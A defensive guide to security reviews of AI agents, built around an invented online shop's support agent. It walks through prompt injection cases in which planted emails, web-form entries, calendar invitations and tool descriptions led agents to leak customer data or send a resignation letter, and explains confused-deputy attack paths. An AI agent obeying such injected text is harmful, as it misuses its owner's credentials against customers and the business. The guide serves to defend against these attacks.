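# Security reviews of AI agents for small teams: what the agent reads, where trust ends, and how far one crafted message can reach

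## How an AI agent works and how one message can steer it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a database, send an email, or issue a refund. A security review determines what the agent reads, who can write to those places, what the agent is allowed to do, and how much harm an attacker could cause by getting the agent to read one message.

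The text an agent reads helps determine what it does next, so an email can give its sender some control over the agent that opens it. This sounds odd to anyone used to ordinary software, where opening an email does not normally give the sender any control over the mail program.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three core components: a model, tools, and instructions. A security review needs a longer list. A language model on its own only produces text and cannot open a mailbox or move money. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools. It feeds the model its context, runs the tool calls the model generates, and returns the results. The agent stack is the whole deployment, including the credentials, data stores, and hosting.

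Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Stripped of detail, the loop has four steps:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the history so far and the new request.
2. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments.
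3. If the model has asked for a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools and produces a message instead.

Suppose a customer emails an AI support agent about a late parcel. On the first pass, the context holds the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the email, and the model outputs a request to search customer records for the sender's address. The harness runs the search and adds the record it finds to the context. On the second pass, the model has that record as well, and outputs a call to the email tool with a drafted reply. The harness sends the reply and adds a confirmation to the context, and on the third pass the model ends the run. The model, rather than a programmer, determined the order of these steps from the text in its context. Different text could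 have led to a different order or different actions.

An AI model's context window is all the input it has when it chooses its next step. The window has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Bolin explains that in Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context grows as the run goes on. An email read on the first pass is therefore normally still there on the thirtieth. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far. This may remove a stranger's exact words, but their influence may remain.

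An agent can use tools that the harness's developers didn't build. Many come through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The harness doesn't necessarily restrict every tool it runs. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that limits file and network access, but Bolin notes that it applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

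### One channel for instructions and data

Developers try to tell the model which text carries authority. In OpenAI's interface, each message in the initial input has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Many models also have a separate role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. In principle, these labels are enough to separate the owner's instructions from a stranger's email.

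The trouble is that the labels are more text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write the situation down formally. Let $I_T$ be the trusted instructions, meaning the system's policy and the user's request, and let $O_U$ be the untrusted observations, such as retrieved documents and tool output. What the model receives is

$$z = \mathrm{concat}(I_T, O_U),$$

one sequence, with the two joined end to end. The application may describe in words where one part stops and the other starts. The model's choice of the next token still depends on all of $z$.

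David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point without algebra in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He argues that inside a language model there is only the next token, with no distinction between data and instructions. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), traces the problem in agents to the way harnesses flatten text from many sources into one context window. The model then has no dependable record of where a sentence came from or what authority it carries. An owner's request to send a customer's details somewhere and the same request inside an incoming email are mechanically the same kind of input.

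Developers train models to give priority to the right roles, and the training has some effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, hid a command to leak a secret file in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Ordinary attacks worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where they worked in 26%. A stronger version worked in 56 to 70%. Their explanation is that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label, and an attacker controls how the text sounds.

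So "the model can tell the difference" is a statement about frequencies, and it helps to have a definition that treats it as one. An early attempt, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), gave a formal account of instruction-data separation for models that answer a single prompt, along with a way to estimate it without access to the model's internals. Alpay and Alpay extend the idea to agents. Fix the trusted instructions, and fix the information that the agent may legitimately take from what it reads. Now compare the attacker's text with a harmless text that carries the same permitted information. The agent passes if, for every practical attacker,

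$$\left|\Pr[\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{attacker's text}] - \Pr[\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{harmless text}]\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is some small number. If an agent leaks a record in 3 runs out of 100 with the attacker's email and in none with an ordinary one, the gap is 0.03. That gap is a reasonable measure of how far a message can steer an agent towards one particular bad outcome.

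A warning in the prompt that tells the model to distrust everything between two markers may shrink the gap, but the attacker's text is still in the context, and nothing outside the model stops the bad outcome if the warning fails. Alpay and Alpay call this kind of warning annotation. They contrast it with enforcement, where software removes the text beforehand or rejects the action afterwards. They tested only two very small models, so the distinction is more useful than their measured rates.

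### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working for someone else.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was supposed to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside the passage instead. It did so even when he added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and attributed the problem to developers building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever the user supplied.

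The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix, when he considers it quite possible that none will ever arrive.

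The indirect form of prompt injection was described a few months after prompt injection got its name. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed that everyone had so far pictured the attacker as the person typing the prompt. When an application fetches documents or web pages by itself, an attacker can leave instructions where it will find them, without ever touching the application. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. An attacker can wait for the text to turn up in a search or deliver it actively, for example by email. They also noticed that an attacker might not have to spell out each step, because the model could sometimes work out the steps from a goal alone.

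A crafted message is one piece of content that an attacker writes and places where the agent will read it. Whether the injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the agent works for. An agent that handles a public support mailbox works for the business and reads strangers' emails as part of that work, so an injection in one of those emails is indirect, even though the attacker writes straight to the agent.

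OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this on the company's own browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. In this internal exercise, as CyberScoop reported it, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative, and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI then trained an updated version against such attacks, but conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

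### The confused deputy

In that demonstration, the attacker never logged in to the user's mail account, but got the agent to use its existing permission to send mail. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a term that long predates language models.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran the compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating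 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

None of the code was wrong when it was written. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources": its own permission, which it needed for the statistics, and the user's, which should have governed the debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate rights on their behalf.

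Hardy considers the obvious fixes first. Making the compiler refuse that one file name would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and refusing the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The engineers tried a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would hand over a capability instead of a file name, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

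An agent fits the pattern closely. Its credentials correspond to the compiler's permission, and the crafted message corresponds to the file name. When the agent acts on the message, the mail server or payment system receives a valid request from a recognised account, and nothing in the request would cause the system to reject it.

David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The compiler's code kept its two purposes apart by sending statistics through one routine and debugging output through another. It only lacked a way to pass that distinction on to the operating system. In an agent, the purpose of each action comes from a mix of text that includes the attacker's. If the model were given two credentials and asked to choose the right one, the attacker's text could influence that choice too.

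For this reason, David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Brauchler (2024), of the security firm NCC Group, had already reached much the same position in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*. This assumption describes what an attack can do if it works, and the Ye figures show that many attempts fail. Still, it means that the choice of tools matters at least as much as the choice of model.

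### The example: a six-person online shop

The example from here on is an online shop with a staff of six. The shop is invented, and so are its figures.

The shop runs a support agent that answers customers' emails. The agent works with one service-account token, a credential that belongs to a piece of software and not to a person. It reads from these places:

- a public mailbox
- the staff wiki, where employees keep internal notes and procedures
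- a table of 12,000 customers, which includes text that customers typed themselves

It has these tools:

- search the customer table, with up to 50 records a call
- send an email to any address
- refund up to €200 a time, to the card that paid
- post in the team chat
- save notes to its own memory, which it can read in later runs

Each incoming email starts a run, and a run can include at most 40 tool calls.

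## What a security review includes and what is on sale

A security review examines one deployment of an agent and produces attack paths backed by evidence and a ranked list of fixes. An attack path is a chain of steps that starts somewhere an attacker can write, passes through the agent, and ends in a harmful effect. In the shop, for example, a stranger could write to the public mailbox and get the agent to look up 50 customers in the customer table and send their details back through the email tool. This path is a guess until a reviewer tests it by sending a harmless version of the message to a copy of the agent. If made-up customer records arrive at an address the reviewer controls, the path becomes a finding.

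The review has to cover the whole deployment because the weak point may be outside the model. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) traces many security failures in agent systems to the software around the model, not just the model's weights. In *AI Security*, the security firm SRLabs describes a company assistant on the public internet that had a debugging mode left on. This gave access to administrator credentials and, through them, to the identity tokens the assistant held, without anyone touching the model. SRLabs notes that this single case doesn't show how common the fault is.

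### Neighbouring services and what they leave out

Providers use "review", "audit", "assessment" and "test" loosely, so a buyer has to look at the work behind the word.

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a running system within agreed limits to see how far they can get. According to CodeIT's *LLM security audit*, the standard kind focuses mainly on applications, infrastructure, logins and access rights. Such a test could miss a confused deputy like the shop's agent, since the stranger never breaks a login. CodeIT's audit of language-model systems adds prompt injection, unsafe tool use and excessive permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, recommends combining the two kinds of testing. For example, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* notes that an MCP server can have both ordinary web flaws and new ones.

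Abacus Group's sample report, *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024), covers an application that answered questions about call transcripts. Two of the eight findings, unsafe output and personal data in the conversation logs, concerned the model and its conversations. The other six were ordinary web security issues, such as outdated encryption settings and missing security headers. The application was not an agent, so the testers did not have to consider actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails.

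Red-teaming a model on its own usually means using prompts known as jailbreaks to try to make it produce things its developer trained it to refuse. The results describe the model regardless of the product it is used in, so they don't cover the shop's token, its 50-record limit or its public mailbox. OWASP wrote its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* partly to help buyers tell meaningful tests from "jailbreak-only" ones. Red-teaming can also test a whole system, and what it covers then depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and why. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, call the threat model the core design feature of red-teaming because it determines which tests are fair and how testers judge the results.

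Functional testing with hostile inputs comes closer to a review. In ActiveWizards' *AI Agent Security Review*, for example, testers check whether crafted inputs can push an agent outside its allowed behaviour. Their list includes prompt injection, tool misuse and whether the agent asks for help when it is unsure, but not credentials, hosting or administrator pages. Although the name might suggest otherwise, ActiveWizards says the service "does not constitute a security penetration test, security audit, or compliance certification".

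An auditor issues a compliance certificate after comparing an organisation's controls with a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company could hold one and still run an agent that emails its customer table to strangers. Testing firms also use certificates in their own marketing. SecureLayer7's *AI agent security testing* lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls. The firm says these cover how it handles a client's prompts and records, and it cites a separate accreditation, from CREST, for the quality of its testing.

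The cheapest option is a self-audit. The *AI Agent Security Checklist*, written for small teams, has the owner list every tool and outside domain the agent can reach, separate tools that read from those that write, and require a person's approval before the agent sends external messages or issues refunds. The shop could do most of this without a specialist, and should do it before paying anyone. But whoever built the agent will tend to check what they had in mind when they built it, and may never test it with an attack.

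### What providers offer and charge

Providers' own pages show what they sell but not how well they do the work. The comparison here covers only a handful of providers and is not a survey of the market.

SRLabs sells three forms of engagement, none of them a fixed package. In an AI Agent Assessment, its testers attack an AI feature that the client has already released, starting with settings and credentials. An Agent Estate Review covers agents that the client runs internally, such as coding assistants on developers' machines. A Model Evaluation measures how well a model does a particular job on the client's material, and what data leaves the machine in the process. The shop would need an AI Agent Assessment. SRLabs declines certification exercises that involve no technical testing, and work that is mainly about alignment, content safety or bias. It doesn't build monitoring systems, but it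 will test the records that a client's harness keeps.

SecureLayer7 describes its method as map, attack, prove. Its testers list each agent, its tools, its credentials and what each can reach, then mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties with different rights. They then attack the running system and try to chain weaknesses together. For each finding, they provide the working attack, the boundary that failed and a fix, then test again after the repair. A review needs all of these steps, because testers must attack the system to confirm which weaknesses are real and need the map to see which other paths exist. Trail of Bits, another security firm, likewise combined threat modelling with attacks when it audited Perplexity's Comet browser assistant.

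Cheaper services drop some of this work or pass it to the client. Agent/MCP Audit Sprint's *AI Agent Security Audit Service* covers one agent, MCP server or part of a product, including its credentials, write actions and routes for injection. The 48-hour target starts only after the provider has accepted the scope in writing and the client has paid.

In *Action-boundary audits for tool-using AI agents*, Jiahao Zhang offers a pilot that the client runs. The client's team tries three to five scenarios on a staging copy, a duplicate of the system kept for testing, and sends back the tool-call traces, which record the tools the agent called and the arguments it gave them. Zhang judges the traces against pass/fail rules written in advance. This produces direct evidence of what the agent did, at little risk to customers, but only for those few scenarios. Zhang argues for testing the agent itself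 because a model's price or size is a poor guide to its safety. On the same 58 scenarios, six recent models averaged from 0.0 to 8.0 unsafe outcomes per run. These figures come from Zhang, who sells the tests but has published the per-model summaries.

For the *AI Agent Security Mini-Audit*, at the bottom of the price range, the seller reviews one workflow using whatever the client sends. Strohecker offers a similar 24-hour service under the same name. Both sellers say their service is not a full penetration test.

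| Offer | What the client provides | What the client receives | Published price | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRLabs, agent assessment | The released feature, then its design and code | Confirmed findings and what the testers ruled out | None | No bias or content-safety work, no certification without testing |
| SecureLayer7, agent testing | The running system | Working attacks, failed boundaries, fixes, re-test | None | None listed |
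| ActiveWizards, adversarial assessment | One production agent or pipeline | Ranked findings, steps to reproduce them, tested and excluded surfaces | None | Not a penetration test, audit or certification |
| Agent/MCP Audit Sprint | Code, cleaned-up documents or traces, without secrets | Boundary map, ranked findings, tests, launch notes | $1,000 | One agent or product slice; its free scanner is "not certification" |
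| Jiahao Zhang, pilot | Traces from a staging copy | Report with trace evidence and fixes | None given | No production access, real customer data or shared credentials |
| *AI Agent Security Mini-Audit* | Redacted screenshots, settings or a short demo | Launch verdict, top five risks, fixes, one re-test reply | $59 | One workflow |

Established firms rarely publish a price for testing an agent. Compass Security's *Security Assessments for AI Applications, AI Agents and Large Language Models* gives none, and Appsecco's *AI agent security testing* offers a fixed quote on request, along with a sample report. SecureLayer7's *BugDazz Autonomous* gives one price, $3,500 for testing a small web application, but its plans cover web applications, programming interfaces and Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing accounts), so that price doesn't show what an agent test would cost.

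Day rates are easier to find because the UK government's G-Cloud marketplace publishes them. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* costs £950 to £1,250 a day. A rate card from another listing, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day and CREST penetration testing at £1,200. At these rates, five days of work would cost £4,750 to £8,000. These prices are for public bodies, and a private client may get a different quote.

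Small providers tend to charge more for reviews that involve more access. *Security review* lists one provider's prices: $500 to assess a demo and documents, $1,200 to map a workflow from a diagram or screen share, and $2,500 to inspect a code repository or staging application. With about $1,000 to spend, the shop would probably get more from a thorough test of one path, from the mailbox through the customer table to outgoing email, than from a quick look at everything.

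According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor favour testers who write attacks for the client's own system, can reproduce their results and have a person verify serious findings. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that check only what the model writes.

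### How much the tester knows

In a black-box test, testers know only what an outsider would know, while in a white-box test they can see the design and code. SRLabs tests from three positions in turn. For the shop, its testers would start as a customer who has only the support address, then also see the agent's instructions and how its tools connect, and finally see the architecture and code. Abacus Group's test was between black-box and white-box, with a walkthrough of the application and a test account with ordinary user rights.

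Black-box testing is appealing because it is realistic. If an outsider gets the customer table in two days, nobody can dismiss the result as due to inside knowledge. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the tester may have run out of time or guessed wrongly about which tools the agent had. Appsecco says black-box testing is often realistic for agents but white-box access can improve coverage, and it agrees on the mix with the client beforehand.

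A client with a small budget has a strong reason to share its code, because testers paid by the day will otherwise spend time rediscovering what the client already knows. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tests of commercial agent products. In one, the developers gave the testers the application code and an infrastructure diagram. The testers did not strictly need either, but having them made the analysis faster, and they thought a determined attacker could work out similar information from outside. The shop can share everything and ask the reviewer to mark which attack paths a stranger could have used without that information.

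A team can share its design with reviewers without sharing live data. Eykholt and colleagues tested that product in an isolated copy to avoid disrupting the real service, and Appsecco also prefers staging environments with test accounts.

### Small teams and hosted agents

A small business may rent its agent from another company, whose code it cannot inspect. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs at larger organisations, divides responsibility in a way that is also useful for small businesses.

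When a company runs the agent itself, it manages the agent's environment, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. A reviewer can then examine nearly everything except the model service. When a provider runs the platform and the harness, it often takes on responsibility for the infrastructure and for keeping each customer's data separate. The customer still decides who can start the agent, which data and applications it can reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action. If the platform stores credentials, the provider must protect them and enforce their limits, while the customer must set those limits and confirm that they work. OpenAI runs such a platform, so it has an interest in how these responsibilities are divided. The provider's obligations to the customer depend on their contract.

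Suppose the shop rents its support agent from a helpdesk company. A reviewer can still do a good deal:

- read the agent's settings and compare the rights it has with the rights it needs
- find out whether the €200 refund limit is a rule in the payment system or only a sentence in the agent's instructions
- send test emails to a trial account and see what the agent does
- check which staff can change the settings or connect new tools

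The third item may need the helpdesk company's consent because, as CodeIT notes, testing depends on what the platform or provider permits. The reviewer usually can't examine the harness code or test whether another customer could reach the shop's data, so the shop has to rely on the provider's evidence for those parts. OpenAI suggests asking outside suppliers for their threat models and past security audits.

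The answer may contain little detail. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025), for its AI sales agent Qualified, confirms that tests took place and describes their scope. It leaves out the vulnerabilities and findings, and refers customers to Salesforce's SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how the company resolves them. The shop should ask its own provider whether the testers planted hostile text in customer content and watched the tool calls. Even if they did, the shop's own settings would remain unchecked.

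Having a small team causes other difficulties. If one person holds every password, that person has to create the reviewer's test accounts and might be tempted to save time by sending the passwords instead. They may also be the only one who can switch the agent off or cancel its token, so a second person needs to be able to do both before testing starts. Because the shop has no security staff, it needs specific fixes it can carry out, such as "remove this permission from the support token", whereas a larger company could work from a general recommendation. ActiveWizards sells repair work separately, but only to clients who have had its assessment.

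### What to hand over before the work starts

The first item is a written scope. Appsecco's lists the workflows, tools, data sources and approval gates in the test (an approval gate is a point where an action waits for a person or an independent rule to allow it), and also what is out of bounds. For the shop, the rest of the package could be:

- the agent's instructions, its tools and their limits, and the harness code or settings
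- a staging copy with invented customers, a test mailbox and the payment system in test mode
- a test token with the same kinds of rights as the live one, valid only in the staging copy
- written permission from any provider whose systems the tests will touch
- the name and phone number of someone who can stop the test at any hour
- the outcome the owner fears most

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the live agent can send email but the staging agent can't, a test in staging will make the live agent look safer than it is.

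The shop should leave live passwords and real customer records out of the package. It should also ask how long the reviewer will keep its material, who can see it, and whether any of it will go to an outside model provider. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's criteria include these questions. They also apply to a one-person service, whose owner may well paste the shop's files into a chatbot to save time.

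### What a usable report contains

Compass Security's reports describe the vulnerabilities, analyze the technical risk, set out the attack scenarios, and list recommendations in order of priority. For an agent, each finding should also show the chain of events. SecureLayer7 gives the input, the tool call and the action that followed, so the client's developer can repeat the attack and later check the fix. OWASP AI Exchange adds the reproduction rate (for example, 4 of 20 runs), because a message that works on one run may fail on the next.

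Abacus Group ranks findings by rating each one high, moderate or low for impact and for ease of exploitation, then combining the two ratings in a grid. Only a finding rated high on both is high risk. One with high impact but low ease is moderate, the same as one with low impact and high ease. A small team reviewing an agent should double-check a moderate rating on a high-impact finding, because a stranger whose first email fails can send another. OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing serious outcomes just because they were rare in testing.

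An owner with no security background also needs a decision about whether to launch. The cheapest service in the table is good on this point because its seller promises a verdict (launch, launch after fixes, or stop), the first fix to make, and pass/fail conditions for checking that fix.

The report should cover the attacks that failed as well. SRLabs tells clients what it has ruled out. Abacus Group recorded, for example, that the server rejected requests without a valid session token, and that attempts to make the server fetch outside addresses went nowhere. Without such entries, an owner cannot tell a path that someone closed from a path that nobody tried. OWASP AI Exchange goes further and treats gaps in coverage as findings in their own right. The shop's report might contain three entries like these:

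| Path | Status | Evidence to include |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email → customer table → email to a stranger | Confirmed | The test message, the tool calls, the number of successes and attempts |
| Customer's email → refund to a card that did not pay | Ruled out | The payment system's refusal of the same request when the tester sent it directly |
| Staff wiki → post in the team chat | Not tested | The reason, such as a staging copy without a wiki |

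If the model itself had declined to make the refund in 20 attempts, the second entry would have to read "no success in 20 attempts", because nothing outside the model would have stopped attempt 21. The payment system blocks only refunds to other cards, so a customer who bought something could still try to talk the agent into a refund they aren't owed.

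## Listing everything the agent reads

A review begins with a list of every source of text that enters the agent's context window. Asked what the shop's support agent reads, the owner will probably name the public mailbox, the staff wiki and the customer table, because somebody connected those on purpose. The list also needs to cover tool descriptions, error messages, the agent's saved notes and the files customers attach to emails, since these may enter the window too.

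### Two meanings of "reads"

An agent that reads the customer table could worry a reviewer for two reasons. Customers typed some of the text in the table, so an attacker's words could reach the model. The table also holds names, addresses and orders, which the agent could send to someone with no right to them. The table is therefore both an entry point, meaning a source that an outsider can get words into, and confidential, meaning that its contents could do harm in an outsider's hands.

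Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. McKerchar treats these as separate conditions in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security firm Sophos. The first two concern what the agent reads, and an agent can meet one without the other.

In ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce agents that The Hacker News (2025) reported, one database held both text from outsiders and sensitive data. Researchers at the security firm Noma entered instructions in a public web form where prospective customers describe what they want. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepted 42,000 characters, and the text went into the company's customer database. When an employee later asked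 the agent about that enquiry, the agent fetched the text, followed the instructions in it, and could leak data from the same database. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

An inventory with one column for "trust" would have hidden this problem. The owner of such a database would probably mark it "internal", which correctly describes who may see the contents but not who wrote them. Separate columns also help with repairs, because limiting who can write to a store doesn't limit how many records the agent can take out of it. An entry point matters even where nothing can leak, because a stranger's email could still cause the shop's agent to issue a refund. When the reviewer later marks the trust boundaries, the entry points form one side of a matrix and the places where the agent's output has an effect form the other.

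### Building the inventory

The work goes in this order:

1. Read the harness's configuration, including the standing instructions and any files it loads at the start of a run.
2. List everything each connector can read with the credential it holds, whether or not the agent has ever opened it.
3. Read the tool definitions, both the descriptions that the model receives and the results that each tool returns.
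4. Take the logs of actual runs and trace each piece of text in the context back to a row in the inventory. Add a row for any text that doesn't have one.
5. For each row, write down who can write to the source, whether that writer is authenticated, whether the agent reads it unprompted, and how long the text persists.

The configuration comes first because logs cover only what has already happened. Suppose the agent reads some source in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent. A reviewer who looks at $n$ runs will miss that source with probability

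$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the agent reads a source in one run in a hundred, a review of 100 logs has a 37% chance of missing it, and a review of 300 logs has about a 5% chance. An attacker who knows about the source can make the agent read it far more often, so a rarely used source still needs a row.

Logs contain things that nobody thought to configure. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) built a test system for MCP servers and a type of inventory that records each tool's description, parameters and trust boundaries, and whether it supplies sensitive data, performs risky actions or both. They could find four of their six classes of developer mistake from these static entries, though not perfectly. They needed a record of what happened during the run to find the other two, which were content passing from one tool into another and text in an image influencing a later tool call.

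Asking the agent what it read is not a reliable substitute for this work. Hao and Tan warn that an agent's own account can omit or rename the tools it called, so they judged every run by the recorded tool calls and the resulting state of the system.

Even good logs may not explain why an agent acted. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have caused it, and the log entry can look the same in both cases. The paper proposes a graph that connects each action to the text, memory and tools behind it, and uses the graph to reconstruct four staged attacks. A small team can get part of the benefit by having the harness store a source label with every piece of text it adds to the context.

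#### The four questions

"Who can write to it" means who can get words of their own choosing into the source, regardless of who does the copying. Database permissions show only which accounts can write to it directly. In the shop, only the web store's software writes to the customer table, but it saves whatever customers type as delivery notes.

Authentication means the system has checked which account a piece of text came from. It gives the shop someone to hold responsible and an account to block. It doesn't make the text safe, and it is of little use when anyone can open an account in a minute. The column should record whether the text comes from an authenticated account and how hard such an account is to get.

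A read is unprompted if nobody on the owner's side has to ask for it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. A sponsored article on Root.cz by Citadelo, a Czech testing firm, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak company data through a crafted email, without the user clicking on it. When a read does require someone to act, that requirement offers little protection if the action is routine, such as a request they make every morning. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, score the interaction an attack needs from 3 (none) to 0 (extensive help from the victim), with 2 for a frequent request, such as asking for today's meetings, and 1 for a less usual one, such as asking for recent documents.

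For persistence, McKerchar distinguishes text that disappears with the session, text that enters the agent's memory and loads again in later sessions, text one agent passes directly to another, and text in a store that several agents share. The original may also outlast the run. An email the agent handled in March is still in the mailbox in June, and an agent that can search old threads may read it again.

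The inventory should also note how the harness changes text before the model receives it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) gave 13 models real web pages containing planted instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs when the pages were reduced to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received the HTML. Khodayari and colleagues think the markup helps because it contains signs that a passage is invisible to human visitors. Part of the difference comes from errors, which ended about a fifth of the HTML runs, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Still, if the shop's harness strips formatting from emails, the model will receive white text on a white background as ordinary text, so the reviewer should read the version the model gets.

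### Sources that teams overlook

Much of what teams miss arrives inside something already on their list. An email can carry a PDF, a photo or a calendar invitation, and different software may pass each one to the model. In Hao and Tan's tests, built around common developer mistakes, attacks through images succeeded in 38.7% of runs, compared with 31.9% over all 2,579 runs. A filter that checks only the body of an email would miss an attack in an attached image.

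Calendar invitations are worth listing in a separate row if the agent can see a calendar. Nassi and colleagues sent their own accounts invitations, emails and shared documents containing injected instructions, then waited for an ordinary request to Google's Gemini assistants, such as a question about upcoming meetings. The 14 attacks they demonstrated included deleting calendar events and opening the windows in a connected home. The attacker needed the victim's email address but not access to the account. Google has since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that tries to detect injections.

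Web forms are easy to overlook because the agent reads the submissions from a database, not from the form itself. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two cases after ForcedLeak. In one, a public enquiry form fed an Agentforce agent, and researchers could get customer data sent out by email. In the other, a SharePoint form had a similar effect on Microsoft's Copilot. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) credits both discoveries to Capsule Security. Both companies have issued patches, but a shop that connects its contact form to a database its agent reads can create the same path without using either product.

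Search results bring in text from people who have nothing to do with the current task. If the shop's agent searches for a common surname, the results may include a record that an attacker created weeks earlier, with hostile text in the delivery notes. The agent then reads that text during a run that another customer started. Web search has the same problem on a larger scale, since anyone with a website can try to appear in the results.

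Error messages often repeat the input that caused the error, even though they look like text the system generated. For example, "No customer found with the name..." may end with a name that a stranger chose. The notice that comes back when an email fails may also contain text from the recipient's mail server.

Some of the text that teams overlook comes with the software. Tool descriptions are part of the agent's context, so anyone who writes one is also writing to the agent. Hao and Tan got malicious descriptions to work in 22.6% of runs. Skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks, belong on the list for the same reason. Li and colleagues include both in their inventory. If a skill is downloaded from the internet, the people who can write to the agent through it include its publisher and anyone who can publish an update.

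Strangers' words can get into the agent's own notes, even though strangers have no access to them, because the agent writes the notes after reading strangers' emails. If a crafted message gets the agent to save a false rule about refunds, the agent will later read that rule as its own note, with no sign of where it came from. The inventory only needs to record that this can happen. How much harm it can do over time belongs in the harm estimate.

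Messages from other agents raise the same difficulty. The shop runs one agent, but a supplier's ordering agent might email it, and the supplier's agent may have read something hostile. Authenticating the supplier's agent would confirm which system sent the message but wouldn't identify everyone whose text had influenced it.

### The shop's inventory

The owner's three sources become eight rows:

| Source | Whose words can be in it | Authenticated? | What triggers the read | How long the text stays | What could leak |
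|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone | No | Arrival, which starts a run | Until someone deletes the email | The message, and older threads if the agent can open them |
| Attachments, including invitations | Anyone | No | Arrival, if the harness extracts the text | Until someone deletes the email | Receipts and other files from customers |
| Customer table, fields that customers type | Anyone who orders or opens an account | By a login that anyone can create | A search that returns the record | Until someone edits the record | Names, addresses, delivery notes |
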